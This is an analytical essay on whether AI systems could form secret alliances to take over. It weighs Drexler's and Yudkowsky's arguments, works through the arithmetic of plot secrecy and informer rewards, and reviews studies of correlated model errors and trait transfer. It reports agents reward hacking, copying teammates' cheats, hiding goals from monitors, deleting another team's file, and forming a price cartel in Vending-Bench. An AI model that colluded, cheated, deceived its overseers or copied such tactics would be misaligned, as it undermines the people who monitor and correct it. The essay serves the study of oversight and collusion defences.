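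A copy of a model that answers one question and then stops would find it hard to keep up a secret alliance. It is in much the same position as a warehouse guard who has never met the other guards, works in a separate building and loses his memory every morning. Guards like that would find it much harder to agree on a robbery than two who had worked together for ten years, because they couldn't reward a partner for keeping a promise or punish one for breaking it, and neither would know whether the other was honest.

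Drexler thinks developers would often choose conditions that make collusion harder, even when preventing it isn't their goal. Anyone who wants a reliable answer has reason to consult several different systems and have others check for mistakes.

Drexler argues that people *can* arrange AI systems so that collusion fails, but a sceptic about takeover also has to believe that they will. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked for days, ran on versions of one company's model and sent each other millions of messages, all of which would make collusion easier. A bank's trading program and a haulage firm's scheduler are much closer to the conditions under which Drexler says collusion is harder, at least until somebody connects them.

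### The arithmetic of a secret

Suppose a plot involves n systems, and each independently keeps the secret with probability p. The chance that they all do is pⁿ. If p is 0.95, a plot among 20 systems stays secret 36% of the time, and a plot among 100 stays secret 0.6% of the time. For a plot among 100 systems to have even odds of staying secret, p would need to be about 0.993.

The longer the plotters wait, the less likely they are to keep the secret. If each system has a 95% chance of staying silent for a year, 20 systems that need five years have the same chance of keeping the secret as 100 systems that need one.

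But a plot may not need every system. If ten of the 20 systems were enough to win, and the plotters told only those ten, the chance of keeping the secret would be 60%. A leak might not end the plot either, because people could ignore or disbelieve the warning. If a plot among 20 systems could withstand one informer, it would have a 74% chance of surviving. With 100 systems and room for five informers, the chance would be 62%, compared with 0.6% if a single informer were enough to end the plot.

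A large population of AIs also gives plotters more potential recruits. One reader of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators often keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough supporters for a coup. Suppose a plot needs five members and each AI has a 10% chance of being willing. The chance that at least five are willing is about 4% in a group of 20 and about 98% in a group of 100.

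The plotters would still have to find them, and would need to approach about 50 AIs, on average, to find five willing ones. If each of the 45 unwilling AIs had only a one in ten chance of reporting the approach, the plotters would have less than a 1% chance of escaping exposure. A large population therefore helps the plotters only if they can tell who is willing before they ask.

### Twenty minds smarter than us

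Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently intelligent AIs could hold such an alliance together. Replying to Drexler in 2022, he imagined 20 minds much smarter than any human that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, and would notice this as easily as we do. Anyone who relies on the AIs to betray one another is assuming that none of them could find a way around an arrangement humans designed, and Yudkowsky sees no grounds for that confidence.

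Yudkowsky suggested that each AI could consider the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and cooperate itself if the estimate was high enough. As with Parfit's Hitchhiker, this relies on prediction, so the AIs might not need to exchange messages. Humans couldn't join because we can't predict the AIs well enough. If we could, he argued, we wouldn't need several AIs to restrain each other, because we could build one that we knew would cooperate with us.

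This is a reason to expect more intelligent AIs to be more likely to keep the secret. If each of 100 AIs had a 99.9% chance of keeping it, their plot would stay secret about 90% of the time.

Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach to safety would require something like a theorem, not just general remarks about smart entities. In his 2019 report, he quotes Christiano's similar complaint that the case for robust collusion "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Drexler also considers superintelligences that could infer one another's existence from very little evidence. He argues that they would also infer the existence of others unlike themselves, including some with the job of judging them, and would conclude that a joint deception was too risky.

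Yudkowsky agreed that there would be no proof. He said some possible set of 20 superintelligences must include a traitor, but developers can choose only from the minds that training produces. He also accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, and asked how people would use them to protect the world from stronger ones that arrived six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker AIs to design and test defences, so that any plotting by later AIs would have little effect.

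After that exchange, both could accept that moderately capable AIs might fail to form a conspiracy, but they still differed over how much safety people could gain from the extra time. Yudkowsky's concession supports scepticism about a coordinated takeover in the next few years. It gives less support to the structural version of the argument, which requires AIs to remain divided however capable they become.

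### A coin toss for the world

In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that two AIs with different long-term plans for the universe must be pure rivals, because only one can carry out its plan. Another replied that having different goals doesn't make them pure rivals.

Suppose two AIs could overthrow humanity and then toss a coin for control. If they are pure rivals, each values its own victory at 1, the other's victory at −1, and defeat for both at 0. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to each AI, which is no better than letting humans shut them both down. Now suppose one AI wants only paperclips and the other wants only pencils. Each values its own victory at 1 and anything else at 0, so the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each. Both could gain from a plot even though neither cares about the other's goal.

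If the plot succeeds with probability r, and failure leaves both AIs with nothing, each can expect r/2 of the prize. Each should join if r/2 is more than it would get by staying loyal or by informing on its partner. At r = 0.4, joining is worth a fifth of the whole prize. An AI is unlikely to get anything close to that from its ordinary job if it values control of the world the way a paperclip maker would.

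Yudkowsky accepted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thought giving them such goals would require far more control over training than developers have.

The calculation assumes that both AIs will honour the coin toss. The participant who thought the AIs were rivals expected any alliance to last only until one member could overpower the other. This is the problem of broken promises that Fearon described. Suppose the weaker AI expects to have a one in five chance of winning that fight. Joining is then worth only 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to it, so humans could win it over with a much smaller share. The same participant saw no reason for two AIs to ally against humans when one could just as well ally with humans against the other. This seems plausible for AIs near our level, but less so if AIs can verify each other's promises and we can't verify theirs.

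Larger plots offer each member less. If 20 AIs had equal chances of winning the prize, each would expect 0.4 ÷ 20 = 0.02 of it, and would also have to consider whether any of the other 19 might talk. Suppose staying loyal is worth 0.01, and a leak would leave the plotters with nothing. If each of the others is 95% reliable, there is a 38% chance that all 19 stay silent. Joining is then worth about 0.008, so the AI should stay loyal. If each is 99% reliable, joining is worth about 0.017, so the AI should join. Whether a large plot forms could depend on small differences in how much AIs trust one another.

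### Paying informers

People can reward AIs for betraying an alliance, much as competition authorities reward cartel members for confessing. The first member to confess can escape punishment altogether, while the others face severe penalties. The lorry maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes this practice and suggests offering AI agents a similar deal, with the largest benefits for the earliest disclosures. Each member of a plot would then have a reason to confess before the others did.

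*Breaking the Secret* (2026) formally models this for AI agents with physical bodies, such as robots. Each agent can either collude or report the collusion. Every rational agent reports if the reward for doing so is larger than what it would gain from colluding in a group that monopolised all the available tasks. The colluders could try to prevent this by taking a deposit from each member and keeping it if the member talks, but in the model this fails because the informer stays anonymous.

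The proof depends on a limit to what the colluders can gain. Somebody could offer more than a monopoly over some tasks is worth, but may not be able to offer more than control of the world is worth. To break up the two-AI plot with a 40% chance of success, people would have to offer an informer more than a fifth of everything at stake. If the informer thought people had only an even chance of keeping their promise, the offer would have to be more than two-fifths.

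A much smaller reward is enough to break up a plot that has little chance of success. At r = 0.02, the threshold for two AIs is only 1% of the prize. This is the main reason to approach AIs while they are still weak, as Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes. In its fictional example, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q never attempts a takeover because it never sees a good enough opportunity, and nobody discovers its misalignment. Its developer later deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually leads to a takeover. A deal with CoCo-Q might have given people the warning they needed. *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a summary of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that AIs powerful enough to take over would probably refuse such a deal.

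*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers a deal that could expose a secret alliance. A developer would promise future resources to a misaligned model it had withdrawn from use, and in return the model would point out where its instances had colluded to sabotage safety research. People could check this evidence fairly quickly, whereas a promise never to attempt a takeover might take years to verify. But both sides would have to gain from the deal and believe each other's promises, and an AI company might lack the authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future resources.

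Researchers have tried small versions of this. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for evidence of their own misalignment and asked each five times. Only two models, both from Google's Gemini family, reported any. One reported that users could prompt it to produce biased content. The other suggested, among other things, that wanting the bounty was itself a subtle form of scheming. *Xodarap's Shortform* describes a July round in which only Gemini 2.5 Flash reported itself.

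Most of these models may have had nothing to confess, so their denials are weak evidence about what a real conspirator would do. The Gemini report also points out that rewarding confessions encourages AIs to exaggerate or invent them. Finlinson and West suggest that models could eventually report misalignment in other AIs, which would be closer to informing on a plot.

Training may affect an AI's honesty more than payment does. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method that rewards a model in training for admitting that it cheated on a test or broke its instructions. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases.

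*Spilling the Beans* reports that training models to admit simple factual errors also made them more likely to reveal hidden goals. Researchers told models to pursue a hidden goal without letting monitors catch them, then questioned them about it. For models with the extra training, the questioning detected hidden goals with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 (the score penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Models without the training lied, and the score was 0.

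These results suggest that developers can reduce p. If training lowered it from 0.95 to 0.7, a plot among 20 systems would stay secret less than 0.1% of the time, down from 36%. But the secret objectives in *Spilling the Beans* came from the researchers' instructions. An AI that had developed a goal of its own, and understood why its developer was training it to confess, might learn to admit minor faults and hide the important one. An AI trained to answer questions about itself also might not volunteer information about an ally.

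### Systems that don't want the prize

An AI would have reason to join a secret alliance only if it had a goal that the alliance could help it achieve. Drexler doubts that highly capable systems must have such goals. For example, an excellent translation system would need to know a great deal about chemistry, sport and human motives, but its task would only be to turn one text into another, which doesn't require a view about who should run the world.

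Drexler argues that most useful work, including the development of new AI, consists of tasks with limited scope and duration. He also argues that, under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, even a superintelligent system could have a small, short-term goal. In 2022 he added that language models can imitate ambitious agents without having ambitions themselves, since their basic training is to predict text.

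Developers have since turned language models into agents that work for days, and customers now connect these agents to their email and bank cards. An agent can work on a long task without having goals that outlast it, so Drexler could still be right about many agents. But his argument is partly a recommendation about how to build AI, and some developers may not follow it. Systems built his way would make poor recruits for a conspiracy, but the remaining AIs might be numerous enough to carry it out without them.

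### Pairs and larger groups

One researcher thought Drexler was right about large, carefully designed groups of AIs and Yudkowsky was right about pairs. With only two AIs and few constraints, the researcher expected collusion to become almost certain as the AIs became more capable.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from AI agents that set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents sell competing products over many rounds. Sellers all profit if they keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. Two agents that ran on the same model and aimed for long-term profit raised prices about 22% above the competitive level, and three raised them by 36%. Four agents raised prices by 11% and took an average of 542 rounds to settle on stable high prices, compared with 195 for a pair. Five agents failed to settle on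 stable high prices within 1,000 rounds, and their prices were 3% above the competitive level.

Some differences between the two agents also limited the price increase. It fell from 22% to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see the other's past prices. An older kind of learning program couldn't interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate, and that pairing never settled on high prices. But pairing a large model with a smaller one barely changed the final price. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so a difference in ability may not prevent collusion.

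This supports several of Drexler's conditions. The agent that sought only immediate profit resembles his systems without lasting goals, and it was a poor partner. But the models were small by current standards, and high prices served the goal the researchers gave them. The agents didn't have to keep a secret, and nobody offered to reward an informer. Their failure to keep a price high is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs much smarter than humans could cooperate.

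### What would settle it

Never having caught a large AI conspiracy is little comfort, because people would discover the failed ones but might not notice a successful one until it acted. Experiments could provide better evidence. Researchers could tempt groups of AIs with something they want and could get only by jointly deceiving people, then offer a credible reward to any AI that informs on the others. By varying the group's size, the mix of models and what they remember, researchers could test Drexler's conditions and estimate p.

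The trend would matter more than any single result. Drexler's position would look much stronger if more capable models were no better at keeping secrets from people who rewarded honesty, and Yudkowsky's would if p rose steadily towards 1, even among models from different developers. Yudkowsky's argument also requires AIs to become much better than people at predicting which models would inform. Researchers could test this by asking models for such predictions and comparing them with those of people using the best available tools.

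Neither test could include minds far beyond any that exist, so Yudkowsky could reasonably say that the results might not apply to such minds. If researchers measured p by testing systems one at a time, they would also need to know how independent the systems' choices were to calculate the odds for a whole group.

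## How independent AI systems are of one another

A plot among 100 systems that are each 95% reliable would stay secret only 0.6% of the time, but that figure assumes that each system chooses independently. Suppose there is some chance that all of them share one disposition, perhaps because similar training gave them the same attitude to human control. The chance that they all join is then

c·p + (1 − c)·pⁿ.

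Here n is the number of systems, and p is the chance that any one of them joins the plot and keeps quiet. The new term, c, is the chance that a common cause makes all of them decide the same way. They then behave like a single system, so they all join with probability p, which gives c·p. With probability 1 − c, they choose separately and all join with probability pⁿ.

If c is 0.1, the first part is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the second is 0.9 × 0.006, or about 0.005. The plot's chance of holding together rises from 0.6% to about 10%. Adding more systems then gives very little extra protection. With c at 0.1, a plot among 1,000 systems would still hold together 9.5% of the time, while one among 1,000 independent systems would almost never hold together.

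This much dependence would be hard to spot by testing systems two at a time. Two independent systems would both join in 90.25% of trials, while two systems with c at 0.1 would both join in about 90.7%. A researcher could easily mistake that difference for chance, even though the same value of c makes a plot among 100 systems about 17 times more likely to succeed.

Similarity between systems can also work in people's favour. If each of 100 independent systems had only a 5% chance of turning against humans, at least one would almost certainly do so. With c at 0.1, there would be a 10% chance that none did. Similarity makes it less likely that at least one system will turn against humans but more likely that all of them will, and a coordinated takeover needs something closer to all of them.

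The formula is crude because it covers only the cases where all the systems are alike or none are. Real systems are more likely to form clusters. If 100 systems ran on five models, and instances of the same model always made the same choice, there would be only five independent choices, and the plot would hold together 77% of the time.

### Copies and products

Instances of one model have identical internal settings, so they are the most likely to act alike. In the 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the case to argue that the number of agents, or even of the companies behind them, is a poor guide to whether they will fail together.

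But copies do not always make the same choice, even with the same instructions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by a forum contributor, describes repeated runs of a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. If each run were an independent choice, the chance of 20 copies all cheating would be less than one in a billion.

They may not be independent in that way, though. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate across the copies fell to 7%. Copies that differ at random when a choice is close could still agree if they all saw the same strong reason to act.

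Products with different names may also run on closely related models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A bank that bought one and a power company that bought the other would have had no obvious reason to think their systems were so alike.

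### Similar data, similar mistakes

Models with no common ancestor can still resemble each other, because their developers train them on much of the same public internet. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Questions on the Helm leaderboard had three wrong answers each, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On average, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

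Having the same developer or the same basic design made two models more alike. Accurate models also tended to share more of their mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that the most capable models may be less independent than one would expect from the number of models on sale.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a different measure. Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right will both be right on 81% of them, so a lot of agreement is unremarkable. Their measure therefore takes the agreement above what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

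κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means that they agree completely. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a confident mistake from a near miss. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

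Both studies may overstate how similar the models are, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models answer all of the easy half of a test correctly and get 60% of the hard half right. Each scores 80%. From those scores alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions, but the actual figure is 76%.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed this kind of data, adjusting for question difficulty. Much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared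 once models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models on Helm were independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity.

This dispute matters a lot for explaining why models agree, but less for estimating the odds of a plot. Some opportunities to seize power may be so good that almost any misaligned system would take them, much as some questions are so hard that almost any model fails. If one opportunity in ten were like that, 20 misaligned systems would all take it, even if they had nothing else in common. A sceptic can use pⁿ only if the systems are unlike one another and also face different situations.

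A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how much shared judgment can matter in a group. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none, which gives a c of roughly 0.26 in the formula. Some of that agreement was probably deserved, since a weak applicant should do badly everywhere, and some firms would have picked the same model. But an applicant who assumed the firms were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of getting no interviews.

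Other evidence that AI systems are alike is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But independent forecasters' errors can also be correlated, because an unexpected event makes them all wrong in the same direction. If three strangers each sensibly gave a candidate a 5% chance of winning an election and the candidate won, all three would have made the same large error.

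Wrong answers are also very different from dispositions, which a plot depends on. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) comes closer to testing dispositions. The researchers built datasets that gave one small model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, an unexpected habit, then trained five other models on the same data. For 72% of the datasets, all five became significantly more likely to show the habit. That share was 85% for one habit and 55% for another, so the same data often, but not always, pushes different models the same way.

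### Models that learn from other models

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, which could pass on more than they intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to choose cats when asked to name its favourite animal, although the word never appeared in that training.

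Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that began training from different random settings. They had a theoretical reason to expect this limit. If two models start from the same settings, a small step towards imitating the teacher's numbers also tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways. If this is right, a company's new model might inherit traits from its old one but not from a rival's.

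The limit now looks less strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting settings, training data, size and design of small models and found some transfer in every case, though it was usually much weaker between different models. When student models were trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that was the same Pythia model, 97% came to favour the teacher's preferred animal more than any comparison student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the starting settings and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

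However, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student wrote its own text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. With this method, a fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tested. Developers increasingly train models this way, so it may matter more in practice than the lists of numbers. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports another case of transfer between rival model families. Researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT, removed every mention of the name from its output and trained Google's Gemma on the result. With enough data, Gemma ranked GPT first among its possible identities.

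The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues gave student models a liking for wolves. It appeared in 50% of answers when the opening instruction matched the one used in training, but without any instruction it appeared in 13%, close to the original 9%. In their experiments, the effect vanished when training adjusted all of a model's settings instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did see the effect after adjusting all the settings, though in a much smaller model.

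A trait can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone noticing, but most of the traits in these experiments were trivial. A hidden wish to help other AIs escape would presumably have to survive both the transfer and later training intended to remove it.

### How much models differ

The leading AI models differ in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to give agents ordinary tasks and record how often they cheat to complete them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was still using.

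GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore cheated nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Rates also differed widely within one company. Gray Swan found 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

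Differences like these would make a broad alliance harder, because the whole group can't join more often than its most reluctant member does. Suppose, for illustration, that these models were as willing to join a plot as they were to cheat. A plot that needed GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could then succeed at most 0.8% of the time, however closely their choices were linked. The formula above doesn't capture this limit because it uses the same p for every system. The limit disappears if the plot can succeed without the reluctant model.

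Other tests show less variety. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on hacking exercises in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the models about their cheating, they also described it as wrong less than half the time. The range of cheating rates is narrow partly because of which companies took part, since models from the same two companies filled the top seven places in Gray Swan's test.

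A model might also have a low rate on a test because it recognises that it is being tested. The line about a benchmark changed Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than its predecessor's, whose cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. If the result holds more widely, though, some of the differences between models in Gray Swan's results may come from how the models behave when they suspect they are being tested.

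People can also choose systems for their differences. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together, as a computer compresses files. If two answers take up much less room together than apart, they share a lot of structure. Models that were further apart on this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests, although the link was modest. Teams of five models chosen for their variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams chosen at random. A government that wanted AIs to check one another could use a similar method to choose systems that are less likely to make the same mistakes.

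### Shared errors and shared goals

Two AI models can make the same mistake, such as giving the same wrong date for a battle, without having the same goals. Similarly, two chess players who learned from the same book may fall into the same trap, but each still wants to beat the other. Shared goals don't imply shared mistakes either. A surgeon and a hospital fundraiser may both want to save patients while making completely different mistakes.

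The studies by Kim, Goel and their colleagues are therefore poor evidence that AIs would form an alliance. Gray Swan's results are more relevant because they concern what agents do, but even two agents that often cheat may have no reason to help each other. One may cheat to finish a coding task and the other to finish a spreadsheet, and neither gains if the other succeeds. Differences between models are likewise poor evidence against an alliance, because models with very different rates of cheating might still agree about whether humans should be able to shut them down.

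Shared errors are a more direct problem for the idea that rival AIs would police one another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A monitor with the same blind spot as the AI it watches could miss a dangerous plan even if the two were not colluding. Similarity might also help AIs predict one another, which Yudkowsky's alliance of superintelligences depends on. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity could help agents cooperate or scheme together, but they did not test this.

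Researchers could measure c directly for the relevant choice by tempting many agents to join in deceiving their overseers, as they would to estimate p, while preventing the agents from communicating. They would repeat this in many situations and compare how often every agent joined with how often all of them would have joined if their choices were independent.

The test would need agents from different companies as well as copies of one model, to show where the clusters were. It would also have to be realistic enough that the agents didn't behave well because they recognised it as a test. None of the similarity studies above ran such a test. Most used multiple-choice questions, and Tieman and Markou left agents that use tools and work together to future research. Even a low value of c would describe only agents that couldn't see what the others were doing, but many agents now work in teams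 where one can see another break a rule and copy it.

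## Whether AI agents coordinate without being told to

An agent that sees another agent break a rule can become much more likely to break it too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The predictions and methods for each experiment were recorded in advance. The agents could cheat by reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

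Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if they couldn't finish the task as described.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where they could open a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

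If four agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 attempts. But once one had cheated and the others had seen the cheating pass the check, the other three would all cheat too about 83% of the time, which testing each agent alone would not reveal.

In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that a submission counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents that worked alone but read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents that worked in teams without reading it cheated in 4 of 68. One careless instruction sent to every agent can therefore lead many of them to cheat, even if they never see each other's work.

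Vaid suggests that agents copy a teammate's accepted cheat either because acceptance looks like permission or because the code shows them how to cheat. Both explanations seem partly right. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

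Other models varied widely. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time with no accepted cheat in view and 86% of the time with one in view, while gpt-5.6-terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's accepted cheat was in view. However, Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Opus 5.5's result doesn't show that Anthropic's models in general are immune.

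### From neighbour to neighbour

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later.

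The planted agent can't have started all of the cheating. It had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 agents in each network that Vaid hadn't planted cheated (11%). Another experiment may explain some of the rest. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. Perhaps they cheated because they could see that honest work didn't pass.

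The cheating in the networks stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Vaid got a different result when one agent solved two problems in a single conversation. If the agent had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, it cheated on the second 70% of the time, compared with 32% if it hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70% to 39%. Much of the habit seems to depend on what an agent can still see of its past, so it could last longer in agents with long memories.

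Warnings worked well if they came early. When a chat message from an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. This is encouraging for people who hope that AIs will restrain one another, but Vaid arranged the warnings, so the experiments don't show that agents would choose to give them.

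Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the agents could gain only a passing result. They also didn't need to agree on anything, since an agent can copy a cheat without trying to help its teammates succeed.

### Agreement on a meaningless choice

Agents may settle on the same choice even when they gain nothing by it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) split a group of agents evenly between two meaningless opinions. They then picked agents one at a time, showed each a list of every other agent's opinion, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

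Most of the ten models tended to follow the majority. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion was roughly

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the other. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The parameter β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either opinion.

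Suppose 60 out of 100 agents support the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent picks that opinion 55% of the time, and the lead tends to shrink. If β is 1, the next agent picks it about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the lead. If β is 3, the next agent picks it 77% of the time, and the lead grows.

Complete agreement requires a stronger pull in a larger group, because a few agents are more likely to disagree at any moment. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that the pull, β, must be above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew. Llama 3 70B could therefore agree reliably only in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest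 size they tested.

More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups, which weakens the hope that a large population of AIs will be unable to agree. But the limits on group size may have little to do with social ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses the result and attributes the limits to how well a model perceives a majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues, however, had found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks. If perception is the problem, giving each agent the totals instead of a list might let much larger groups agree.

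The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. De Marzo said that "a basic ingredient is in place", but did not claim that agents can already work together on complex tasks (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). Every group consisted of copies of one model, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

The choice also had to be meaningless, so the researchers used arbitrary letters as the options because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". Whether to obey humans is a meaningful choice, and a model's own preference might matter far more than the majority's.

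A group of agents can also settle on an option that its members individually did not prefer. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how agents converge on one of two words. In an example from City St George's, the London university that publicised the work, Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" to "gay" settled on "gay" in groups of six or more. The group size at which the choice became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

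Conventions could do harm without anyone intending it. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two follow-up studies suggest the same tendency to conform can lead models to adopt wrong answers and unsafe values. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes simple agents that amplified one another and pushed shared narratives online without human direction. Neither result requires the agents to have goals beyond their assigned task.

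### Price cartels between rival models

Agents competing for money have a clearer reason to coordinate. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the arena. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the other members as Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, this one therefore included models from three rival developers.

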